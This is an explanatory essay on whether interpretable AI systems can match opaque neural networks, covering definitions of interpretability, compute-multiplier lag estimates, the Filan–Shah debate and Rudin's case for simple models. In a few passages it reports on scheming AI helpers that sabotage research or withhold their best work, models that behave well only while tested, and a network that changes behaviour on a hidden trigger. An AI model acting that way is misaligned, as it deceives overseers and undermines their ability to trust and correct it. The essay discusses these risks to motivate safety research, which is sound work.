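# Whether interpretable AI systems can become competitive with opaque ones

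## What interpretable, opaque and competitive mean

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms people can follow, how an AI system gets from its inputs to its outputs. A system is opaque if nobody, including its developers, can follow its computation from end to end. The most capable systems of 2026, which are large neural networks, are opaque. A system is interpretable, or transparent, if people can follow its computation well enough to predict and check it. Researchers have built interpretable systems for decades, mostly small ones for narrow tasks. They disagree about how much capability a system must lose to be interpretable, and about whether interpretable systems could ever replace the large opaque ones. They disagree partly because "interpretable" and "competitive" each cover several properties, and a system can have one of these properties without the others.

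### Neural networks, and why their weights do not explain them

A neural network is a long calculation made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a stored number that sets how strongly that input counts), adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. A common rule turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the total is −2, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, it would output 4. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

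The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of a kind called the transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, so that the list for the end of a line of code can register that a bracket is still open. A block of neurons then transforms each list separately. Both steps add their result to what is already there:

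new list = old list + attention output + neuron-block output

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The model predicts the next token of a passage, an algorithm measures the error (the "loss") and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the target, and have to discover afterwards what method the training produced.

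Mechanistic understanding means knowing what the parts of a model compute and how they combine, for any input. A developer can print out every weight and repeat any of the model's calculations exactly, yet still lack this understanding, because the weights alone do not show which facts the model used, how it combined them, or whether the same steps would work on a new input. Testing the model's outputs does not settle these questions either. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour can compute their answers in very different ways, one of them using a shortcut that fails in other situations.

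Trying to understand an ordinary language model by studying one neuron at a time tends to fail, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. It remains unproven for large language models, and neurons that represent several concepts can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every concept.

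A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to express the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, which they name by looking at the text that activates the feature most strongly.

A circuit is a small set of connected parts inside a network that carries out one identifiable task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 12 nodes and 9 connections that determines whether a Python string should close with a single or double quotation mark.

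Another circuit from the same OpenAI team shows how understanding a model, beyond having a printout of it, can help predict its mistakes. The circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. This average is diluted as the text gets longer, so the circuit should misjudge the nesting of long lists, and the whole model did so when the researchers tested it. Interpreting each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day and explained one narrow behaviour of a small model.

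### The senses of "interpretable"

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, provides the standard classification of the meanings of "interpretable". Researchers still use its categories. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses them to choose which models to compare, and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can understand each tree as a whole.

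That cap is meant to keep models simulatable, in Lipton's term. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A decision tree of four or five yes-or-no questions about a patient qualifies. Size matters more than the type of model, and a very deep tree or a long list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. To produce one token, a model with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications, which would take a person more than thirty years at one per second. No capable language model could be simulatable as a whole, though a small piece of one, such as the quotation-mark circuit, can be.

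A weaker demand, which Lipton calls decomposability, is that each part of a model should have its own meaning. For example, a linear model might estimate the risk of flu by adding up weighted facts about a patient. Each weight represents the strength of one factor, and a reader can understand it without holding the whole sum in mind. But Lipton warns against trusting such readings too far, because the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

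Lipton also describes algorithmic transparency, a form of transparency that applies to the training method. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. A linear model with many thousands of inputs still has this guarantee, even though it is unreadable.

Finally, people call a system interpretable when it gives reasons for a particular output. For example, a saliency map highlights the pixels that would most affect an image classifier's output if they changed, and a chatbot can write a justification for its answer. Lipton notes that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since the processes by which people make decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them. A machine's explanation can also differ from the computation it is meant to explain. A saliency map can change a great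 deal when a single pixel moves, and a fluent justification may have little to do with how the system calculated its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output.

Lipton advised that any claim of interpretability should first fix a definition. The choice of definition matters a good deal if the purpose is to trust a system with building other systems. Even faithful explanations of past outputs do not show what the system will do with a new kind of input, but understanding its parts and how they combine might.

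### Interpretability that developers build in, and interpretability they add afterwards

Built-in interpretability comes from constraints on a model's design or training. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, a bird classifier first predicts a list of named attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from that list alone. Post-hoc interpretability means analysing a model that its developers trained without trying to make it understandable. A typical example is running a sparse autoencoder on a finished language model.

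*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts interpretability as built in if the readable components lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. In the bird classifier, for example, replacing "red wing" with "black wing" may change the predicted species. A sparse autoencoder normally sits beside the model, which runs just as well without it, and reconstructs the model's activity only approximately. Some designs fall in between. A concept bottleneck with a side channel recovers accuracy by letting unlabelled information flow around the named concepts. The survey counts this design as built-in, although the explanation matches the computation less closely.

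*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps. One holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. The other believes that black boxes can be explained too, though it may be hard, and that they will be more widely applicable. The camps therefore disagree partly about whether explanations are faithful and partly about how much performance, if any, is lost by designing a model to be explained. The loss is disputed even for simple prediction tasks.

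Madsen and colleagues criticize both camps. Their objection to built-in methods is that designers often constrain only one part of the model, so a model labelled interpretable may still be partly opaque. Neural module networks, for example, answer a question by assembling a readable program, such as "find the items, filter them, take the largest number", but each step is itself an opaque network with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

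### Two kinds of competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness to compare schemes for making AI safe. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could afford to build the system this way without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

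A method can be competitive in capability but not in cost, or the reverse. Training an agent in elaborate simulated worlds might produce a very capable system but be far too expensive. A system that imitates a large group of people consulting one another might be affordable but fail at problems that need an insight nobody can break into steps. The same is true of interpretable systems. A short list of rules costs almost nothing to produce but can't write software, while an interpretable language model that needed fifty times the usual compute might do everything its opaque counterpart does but be too expensive for anyone to want to buy.

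Opacity can make a method less competitive. One of Hubinger's proposals has people inspect the model at intervals during training, and he observes that the proposal would lose its training competitiveness if training did not produce models transparent enough to pass inspection. Where developers insist on such inspections, an opaque method may be slower than an interpretable one.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger wrote with co-authors, keeps the division but renames the training half "implementation competitiveness". It connects both halves to the "alignment tax", meaning the capability lost or the extra resources needed to make a system safe. Making a system interpretable adds to this tax when it reduces capability or takes more compute and labour.

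### Parity at equal size, at equal compute and against the frontier

An interpretable system reaches parity when it matches an opaque one. The claim means little until someone says what the comparison held fixed.

Parity at equal size compares models with the same number of weights, but interpretable designs can make "size" ambiguous. In their sparsest models, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set all but about one weight in a thousand to zero. A billion-weight model built this way would have about a million nonzero weights. It could reasonably be compared with an ordinary model of a billion weights or one of a million, and that choice could determine whether it counts as competitive.

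Parity at equal training compute instead means that the models perform equally well when trained with the same number of operations, a measure closer to what a developer pays for. This comparison puts the sparse model at a disadvantage because its training procedure still calculates gradients for the weights it sets to zero.

Parity with the frontier means matching the most capable general models at a given date. This is the most demanding standard in practice, because the best models keep improving and because matching them depends on money as well as method. An interpretable design could be as efficient as an opaque one and still never reach the frontier if nobody with a frontier budget adopted it, while an inefficient design could reach it if its backers outspent everyone else.

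### The compute multiplier and the lag in years

The compute multiplier, k, is the number of times more training compute an interpretable method needs to reach the same performance as an opaque one. At k = 1, the two perform equally well with the same compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this ratio the more efficient method's "compute-equivalent gain": if one method needs three times the compute of another to reach the same loss, the other has a gain of 3. Engineers usually mean a gain when they speak of compute multipliers. *Compute Multipliers* (2023), for example, treats a discovery that raises efficiency by 20% as equivalent to 20% more chips. By contrast, an interpretable method's effective compute is its actual compute divided by k.

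A multiplier is easier to picture as a delay. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, and a team with a frontier budget C trains an interpretable model. The budget buys the performance that an opaque method would get from C/k. Opaque developers had a budget of C/k some years ago, and the number of years, L, is however long it takes compute to grow k-fold:

g^L = k, and so L = ln k / ln g

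Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts g at 5 for frontier language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. With k = 16, the interpretable team is ln 16 / ln 5 = 1.7 years behind, and with k = 100 it is 2.9 years behind. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of k, a method a thousand times less efficient would trail by only a little over four years.

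| Compute multiplier k | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 3.0 years | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 years | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The columns for 4 and 6 are the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for its estimate. The column for 2.5 is the yearly growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold. Leading laboratories' computing power has grown faster than that total because they have taken a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production within a few years. If g fell to 2.5, the same multiplier would mean a longer delay, because opaque developers would have taken longer to cross the same gap in capability.

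Whether a method is training-competitive in Hubinger's sense depends on how the delay compares with a team's lead over its rivals. A team three years ahead could adopt a method with k = 16 and still be in front, but a team six months ahead could not.

The formula is a rough guide, and its largest omission is algorithmic progress. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If interpretable methods benefited fully from every such improvement, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year and the lag at k = 16 would fall from 1.7 years to 0.7. If the improvements worked only for opaque models, the interpretable team would fall a further 0.6 years behind each year. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much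 an interpretable design differs from the standard one. Research on the interpretable method can also reduce k.

The multiplier k may also vary with scale. The same Epoch AI article cites a comparison in which the transformer's advantage over an older architecture, the LSTM, was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A multiplier measured on small models could therefore be far too high or far too low for frontier models.

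Unequal budgets also lengthen the lag. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. An interpretability programme with $400 million a year would have a hundredth of that. The hundredfold gap multiplies k, so a method with k = 16 would behave like one with k = 1,600, and at g = 5 the lag would be 4.6 years.

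Training compute also leaves out the researchers' time and the compute needed to run the finished model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call their sparse models extremely inefficient to deploy as well as to train. A more serious problem is that the formula works only if enough compute can bring an interpretable method to the level of opaque ones while keeping it interpretable. The same team had difficulty keeping its models interpretable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. If a method stops being interpretable before it reaches the target, k has no finite value, and the method will not catch up with time.

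## The argument that transparent methods must catch up first

An interpretable method that trails the opaque ones by two or three years could still be useful for many jobs. The parity argument concerns one job in particular, building the next and more capable interpretable system, and concludes that an interpretable method cannot help with it until the method has caught up. The argument has five premises:

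1. Building a more capable system that people can understand takes more skilled labour than people can supply.
2. The rest of the labour must come from AI systems that people can trust.
3. People can trust an AI system only if they understand how it works.
4. Only an AI system near the frontier has enough skill for the work.
5. If an interpretable method lags, developers pass it over and deploy opaque systems instead.

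The first four premises together imply that the AI helper must be both interpretable and close to the frontier. The fifth adds a deadline, since a method that nobody uses attracts little money or talent and may never catch up. Parity here means performance at or near the frontier, so matching an opaque model of equal size would not be enough.

The argument has no standard statement, and its premises come from several authors. The closest to a full version is *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture. The proposal is to stop training ever larger black boxes and instead build systems from simpler parts that people understand. Developers would keep these systems within the range of human ability and track any parts that nobody understands. People could then use the systems on harder problems, such as how to align an AI far more capable than humans.

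Conjecture concedes that this is a slower path to general AI, and compares it to chess, where Deep Blue took much custom human work and was far weaker than the simpler AlphaZero. The proposal does not explain how a slower path would remain viable in a race. One reader asked whether the plan depended on lawmakers banning end-to-end deep learning. Another thought it was seven years too late, even if the aim was only to get within five years of the best AI.

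### What each premise rests on

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general case for the first premise in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He considers all research on making advanced AI safe, which includes building understandable systems. He expects that learning to build a superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of work in a short time, and people are slow and scarce. He most fears that AI will speed up the research that makes AI more capable while the pace of safety research still depends on people.

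Carlsmith also says that human labour might be enough if the problem is easy, AI advances slowly, or the world agrees on a long pause. In any of these cases, people could build better interpretable systems themselves and would not need parity to begin.

Read strictly, though, the first four premises make parity impossible. If people cannot build a more capable interpretable system, and any AI that helps them must already be interpretable and near the frontier, then nobody can ever build the first such system. Urging researchers to reach parity would be pointless. A defender therefore has to weaken at least one premise, for example by claiming that people could bring an interpretable method level now, while the frontier is still within reach, but could not do so later.

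The helpers could also improve in steps. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith describes a chain in which each generation of AI, once its developers have made it safe, works on the safety of the next. An interpretable system would then need only enough skill to help make the next generation safe, which weakens the fourth premise.

The second premise rests on the risk that an untrustworthy helper could do harm while appearing to help. Carlsmith worries about AI systems that pursue power covertly, which he calls scheming. A schemer could sabotage its research or withhold its best work. He considers trying to get good research out of such systems anyway by checking their output closely, but finds the idea quite scary. If it worked, the premise would fail, because opaque helpers would be good enough. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, a method that AI agents found for reducing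 deception in a model has already outperformed experienced researchers' ideas.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and struggle to rule it out, because they do not understand a model's internal mechanisms. This is the usual reason for tying trust to understanding. It supports the claim that understanding would help, but the third premise goes further and makes understanding the only basis for trust. Carlsmith disagrees with that premise in part. He thinks that if developers can exclude scheming, studying how AI systems behave can be extremely powerful even without much transparency. But he also thinks it could be quite difficult to exclude scheming in advanced systems by behavioural tests alone. The premise is therefore most plausible for the most capable helpers, which might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.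 If the premise is false, a developer could rely on an opaque helper with a long record of good behaviour.

The standard in the fourth premise, "near the frontier", rises as AI improves, while the difficulty of a given piece of research is fixed. Carlsmith sets the bar for an AI researcher at the level of top human experts. An interpretable method that lagged opaque ones by L years would reach that level L years after they did. The premise is therefore true only while the frontier is just reaching the necessary skill, or if the work gets harder as fast as the frontier advances. Without that premise, a lagging interpretable system could start to help well before parity, and the remaining question would be whether it helped in time.

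That depends on the fifth premise. The best case for it comes from the research organisation Ought (2022), which compared supervising an AI's process with supervising its outcomes. In a process-based system, people understand the steps and supervise each one. Outcome-based systems use end-to-end training, which adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result. Ought expected both kinds to be hard to abandon once entrenched, but outcome-based systems to be much harder. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had already replaced structured systems with end-to-end ones, and Ought admitted that nobody knew how to make the structured systems competitive on standard benchmarks.

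Yet Ought did not conclude that process-based systems had to match the others. It thought that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would probably switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, as long as these were a realistic option by then. A law could have a similar effect. In either case, a lagging method would keep its users and could keep improving. However, the deadline is closer than it was in 2022 because, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), frontier models now help develop their successors. Each opaque model that helps build the next makes it harder for methods without such help to keep pace.

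### Filan's two conditions

In a 2020 post, Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student working on neural network transparency, argued that developers should find out before deployment whether a system was able to cause human extinction and whether it might try. He thought this would require mechanistic understanding. He assumed that advanced AI would consist of large neural networks and that training could not show how they would behave in use, because developers cannot simulate every situation. For example, a network might behave well throughout training but change its behaviour on seeing the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody could factorise it. Those factors would appear only in the real world.

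Filan's first condition is that the tool for reading a network, and whatever interprets the tool's output, must be algorithms that people trust. Neither should be a machine-learning system unless developers have already made it transparent and verified it. He allowed a verified system to help people read a larger one, which could then help with the next. Ought had a similar process in mind when it allowed a component to come from "something whose behavior we understood".

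This condition rules out asking one opaque language model to explain another and trusting the answer. But it is narrower than the parity argument, because Filan restricted which systems may read a network and did not discuss which may design one. An opaque model could propose a design for a trusted tool to check. Filan also did not say that the reader must be as capable as the network it reads. He preferred tools that were simple, mathematical and as free of machine learning as possible. If such tools can read a frontier network, verified AI never has to approach frontier capability. The parity argument follows from Filan's condition only if reading a very capable network requires a very capable reader.

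The second condition is that making a model transparent should reduce its performance little or not at all. Filan doubted that anyone could design a capable transparent model by hand. He hoped instead to add a term to the training objective that rewards transparent structure, so that training would produce a readable network.

Filan had some reasons to think this could take little extra effort. Researchers had restricted a network's weights to a small random subspace (a limited set of directions in which they could vary together) and still found good solutions. Others had argued that many different models perform about equally well on the same task, so some of them might be readable. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the first result did not carry over to simply using fewer neurons. He also argued that having many good models does not mean one can find readable ones,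 just as having many NBA players does not mean one can find short ones. Filan accepted that the implication does not hold and that the evidence was only suggestive. Shah also objected that the claimed successes of simple models came from simple tasks.

### What it costs to understand a network

Shah's main objection was the cost. He expected the difficulty of understanding a network mechanistically to grow at least in proportion to its complexity, and probably faster. He suggested that even if Filan's research on modular networks worked perfectly and the difficulty grew only in proportion, an understood system would cost 100 times as much as a black box. Filan agreed that 100 times was probably too expensive, but he thought the estimate was too high if it came from OpenAI's long study of an image classifier, since later researchers would know what to look for.

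Shah answered that he had made the number up, and that an estimate from existing work would be far worse:

cost of training an image classifier ≈ $50

cost of understanding one ≈ 10 person-years × $250,000 = $2.5 million

ratio = $2,500,000 / $50 = 50,000

He then considered whether the ratio would fall if the cost of training included more than computation. He thought that counting researchers' time and the search for good training settings would each reduce it by a factor of two at most, and that counting data collection might reduce it by a factor of ten. All three together would leave a ratio of 1,250.

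Shah's ratio compares the cost of interpreting one trained network with the cost of training it, so none of these figures is a compute multiplier. The estimate may also be too high, because the ten person-years went into pioneering work that others would not have to repeat, or too low, because by Shah's account the researchers were only "maybe getting close" to a mechanistic understanding.

Whether the ratio would be as bad for larger models depends on how the two costs grow. Filan made a rough estimate from an early study of language models. In that study, the loss fell as C^−0.05 when compute C was the limit, and as N^−0.08 when the number of weights N was the limit. If the two can be equated, which Filan said was not at all obvious, then

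C^0.05 ∝ N^0.08, and so C ∝ N^1.6

Training cost would then grow faster than the number of weights. If the effort needed to understand a model grew only in proportion to its weights, the ratio of that effort to training cost would fall as models got larger. Shah found this plausible but doubted that the effort would grow that slowly.

Even on Filan's more hopeful assumption, understanding a large network would be enormously expensive. A training run of $100 million costs 2 million times as much as Shah's $50 classifier. By the formula, its network would have about 8,700 times as many weights and take 8,700 times as much work to understand, or roughly 87,000 person-years, at a cost of $22 billion. The cost of understanding would fall from 50,000 times the cost of training to about 220 times, but the work would still be far beyond any existing research team. This is a long extrapolation from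 a guess about one image classifier, but it shows why the first premise is plausible for anyone who wants to understand a large network in full, and why using AI to do the work is so tempting.

### Building from parts that people understand

Filan and Shah also disagreed about what counts as understanding. Shah compared a network to a laptop. Engineers design laptops to be understandable, but after years of computer science he still did not understand them mechanistically. Filan replied that no single person needs to, as long as the company's engineers understand the intermediate subsystems and how they combine. Shah then withdrew the example.

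Another participant in the discussion pointed out that engineers had built up laptops over years of research, and could perhaps do the same with neural networks. Shah said this would mean training a few small networks that each do one thing, and studying them until the developers understood them. The developers would then use these modules to build others that do bigger things, understand those in turn, and continue until they had a general system. He agreed that a team working this way could understand its network as well as a manufacturer understands a laptop. But he objected that the team would lose a lot of competitiveness by developing modules one at a time, when its rivals could train everything end to end.

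Ought saw a further difficulty that would remain after the modules were finished. Developers who start with meaningful parts can almost always improve a chosen score by tuning them jointly, but the parts then soon lose their separate meanings. To keep its system readable, a team would have to repeatedly turn down these gains.

One compromise raised in the same discussion was to train a moderately capable system end to end, work out what its modules do, and reuse those modules when training a smarter system. Developers would get the benefit of end-to-end training in the first stage and have a smaller network to interpret. If the work of interpretation is proportional to the number of weights, a system with a hundredth of the weights would take a hundredth of the work. Developers could also use an opaque system without having to trust it, because people would check each module before reusing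 it.

It works only if the middling system has modules that people can identify, and if those modules do the same job in a smarter system. Shah did not expect modules that people can understand to be easy to find, even where they exist. He also warned that every simplified account of a module leaves something out, which can hide problems. In response, Filan proposed retraining a module until it matched people's account of it, hoping that any remaining errors would make the system worse at its job but not dangerous. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

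### How much skill a lag costs

The compute multiplier gives a lag in years. The effect on skill depends on how fast the frontier moves, and a comparison of two models gives a sense of the scale. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's ability by the length of task it completes half the time, with length counted as the time a skilled person would need. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours:

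16 hours / 3.5 minutes = 960 / 3.5 ≈ 274

A method three years behind the frontier in March 2026 could have been behind by a factor of over 270 in task length. A multiplier of 100 produces a lag of almost three years when frontier compute grows fivefold a year. At the average pace of those three years, each year of lag shortens the tasks a method can handle by a factor of about 6.5, and six months of lag shortens them by a factor of about 2.5.

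Sixteen hours is a lower bound. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). The GPT-4 figure comes from the earlier table. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that other work will depend on.

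The comparison may also overstate what an interpretable method would lose. GPT-4 lacked three years of improvements in algorithms and data as well as growth in compute. An interpretable method that used the better algorithms and data would do better than GPT-4 did. Even so, a helper that manages tasks of a few minutes could at best do small pieces of a job such as interpreting a circuit, which took researchers about a day in the study by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues. This supports the fourth premise for long lags, but much less for a lag of six months, when the helper might still manage tasks of six hours.

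### How long the gap would take to close

How quickly research could shrink the multiplier is unknown, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that an interpretable method starts with k = 100 and that research halves the multiplier every year. After t years,

k = 100 / 2^t

and k reaches 1 when t = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years. If AI help doubles the pace, so that k halves every six months, the gap closes in 3.3 years.

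A team with a six-month lead over its rivals could adopt the method before k fell to 1. If compute grew fivefold a year, the team could switch without falling behind once k reached √5, or about 2.2. That would take 5.5 years without AI help and 2.7 years with it.

The dispute is over which AI systems the researchers may use for help. Opaque frontier models are available from the start and could make the 3.3-year path possible, but under the second and third premises the researchers may not rely on them. Interpretable models satisfy those premises but may be too weak at first. If they begin to double the pace only when k has fallen to 16, people working alone would need 2.6 years to get that far, and the remaining four halvings would take another two, for a total of 4.6. On these invented numbers, refusing opaque help adds about 1.3 years to the 3.3-year path, and insisting on parity before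 accepting any AI help adds 3.3.

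## The view that interpretable models give up little accuracy

All of these calculations assume that an interpretable method starts at a disadvantage. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) disputes that assumption for many high-stakes decisions, calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. On any task where she is right, the compute multiplier is close to 1, and accuracy is no reason to prefer an opaque model.

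Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables in which each column stands for something meaningful, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. On such data, she writes, complex models often do no better than simple ones once an analyst has prepared the data well. The complex models include neural networks and combinations of many decision trees, while the simple ones include short lists of rules and logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability. She allows that some high-stakes problem might need a complete black box, but she had not met one in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

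Rudin also thinks the usual test is unfair to simple models, because researchers run several algorithms on an unchanged dataset, whereas in a real project an analyst who can read a model may notice and correct errors in the data. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. When the data were held constant, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models used only a few meaningful features. However, a team could also use readable models to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the result.

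### Two readable models at work

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

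A 23-year-old with three prior offences meets the second rule, so the list predicts an arrest. The prediction changes when the person turns 24, and anyone can see that cut-off and object to it.

An algorithm called CORELS found this list by searching for the one with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The setting λ is the accuracy that the analyst would give up to remove one rule. In an invented example with λ = 0.01, a three-rule list that is wrong 35% of the time scores 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38, which beats the 0.33 + 0.20 = 0.53 of a twenty-rule list that is wrong 33% of the time. The formula therefore includes a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, but Rudin claims that the accuracy lost is often close to zero.

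The best rule list is hard to find because there are so many possible lists. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking each one, and it solved this problem in under a minute. Older methods add conditions one at a time and can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy in interpretable models may come from poor search methods like these.

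Scoring systems are another readable form, common in medicine. Each fact about a person adds or subtracts a whole number of points, and the total s gives a risk of 1 / (1 + e^−s). An invented system for predicting whether a borrower will default might look like this:

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −2 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | +1 |
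| Less than a year in current job | +1 |
| Bank account open for ten years or more | −1 |

A borrower who has missed a payment, has large debts and has held an account for fifteen years scores −2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 0, a risk of 50%. If a loan officer learns that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, the score falls to −2 and the risk to 12%. Rudin stresses this advantage because decisions often depend on facts outside the database, and a person cannot easily tell how much such a fact should change an opaque score.

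Rudin compares the three-rule list with COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two made each kind of error at similar rates, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A longer form is also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-entry forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one.

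Matching COMPAS does not show that three rules can match a neural network, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Her more relevant evidence is that standard machine-learning tools and interpretable ones predict reoffending about equally well, across many definitions and types of crime.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expert labour to build. They can also be hard to sell, since a company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if it published a model made up of three rules. The popularity of opaque models is therefore poor evidence that they are more accurate. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

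### Why she rejects explanations added afterwards

The common compromise is to keep an opaque model and train a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the original in every case, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which ones.

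An explanation can also match every prediction and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. A second model that uses race could imitate the first quite accurately, but a defendant who relied on it for an explanation would wrongly conclude that race was the reason for the prediction. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

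Saliency maps have a different fault, which is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

These criticisms apply most directly to explanations that imitate a model's outputs or highlight its inputs. They apply less directly to circuits, which are claims about the model's internal computation that researchers can test by changing the parts involved. Rudin also accepts that an imperfect explanation can be useful. She describes a network that read x-rays partly by detecting the word "portable", which identified the type of machine, and says that either an interpretable model or an explanation of the opaque one would have exposed the problem.

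### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's examples show that accurate simple models sometimes exist, and the Rashomon argument is meant to explain why they should be common. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Similarly, many different models can fit the same data about equally well.

For a class of models F and a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best:

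Rashomon set = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + ε}

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon ratio as the volume of this set divided by the volume of the whole class. Roughly speaking, it is the share of all possible models that are good. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On a great many datasets, very different algorithms perform about equally well.
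2. This suggests that the Rashomon set is large and varied.
3. A large and varied set is likely to include some models with a further property, such as being short.
4. An analyst therefore has reason to expect an accurate simple model before starting to look for one.

The third step depends on how the simple models are spread. Suppose that a share r of the models in a class are good, and that m simple models are scattered through the class at random. The chance that at least one simple model is good is

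1 − (1 − r)^m

With r = 1% and m = 500, the chance is over 99%. With r at one in a million, it is 0.05%.

Simple models are not a random sample of the class, however, and they may all lie in a part of it where no model is good. Rohin Shah pointed out this gap in the argument with his example of short NBA players.

The 2019 paper's proof that simpler models exist depends on added assumptions. It would be enough to assume that every model in the class is within some fixed distance of a simple one. Then, if the Rashomon set contains a model and everything within that distance of it, the set must also contain a simple model. The assumption is plausible for a table with ten columns, where a few rules can approximate most sensible ways of using the columns, but implausible for photographs, because no short list of rules about pixels behaves much like a good image classifier.

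Noise in the data gives a more practical reason to expect simple models to do well. If two people have identical records and only one is arrested again, no model given only the records can predict both outcomes correctly. When chance decides many outcomes, a complex model has little extra pattern to find and may instead fit random variation in its training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues from this that analysts with noisy data should expect simpler models to perform well, even if they don't know how much noise there is. The paper also reports that, in tests on 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as decision trees and linear models became more complex.

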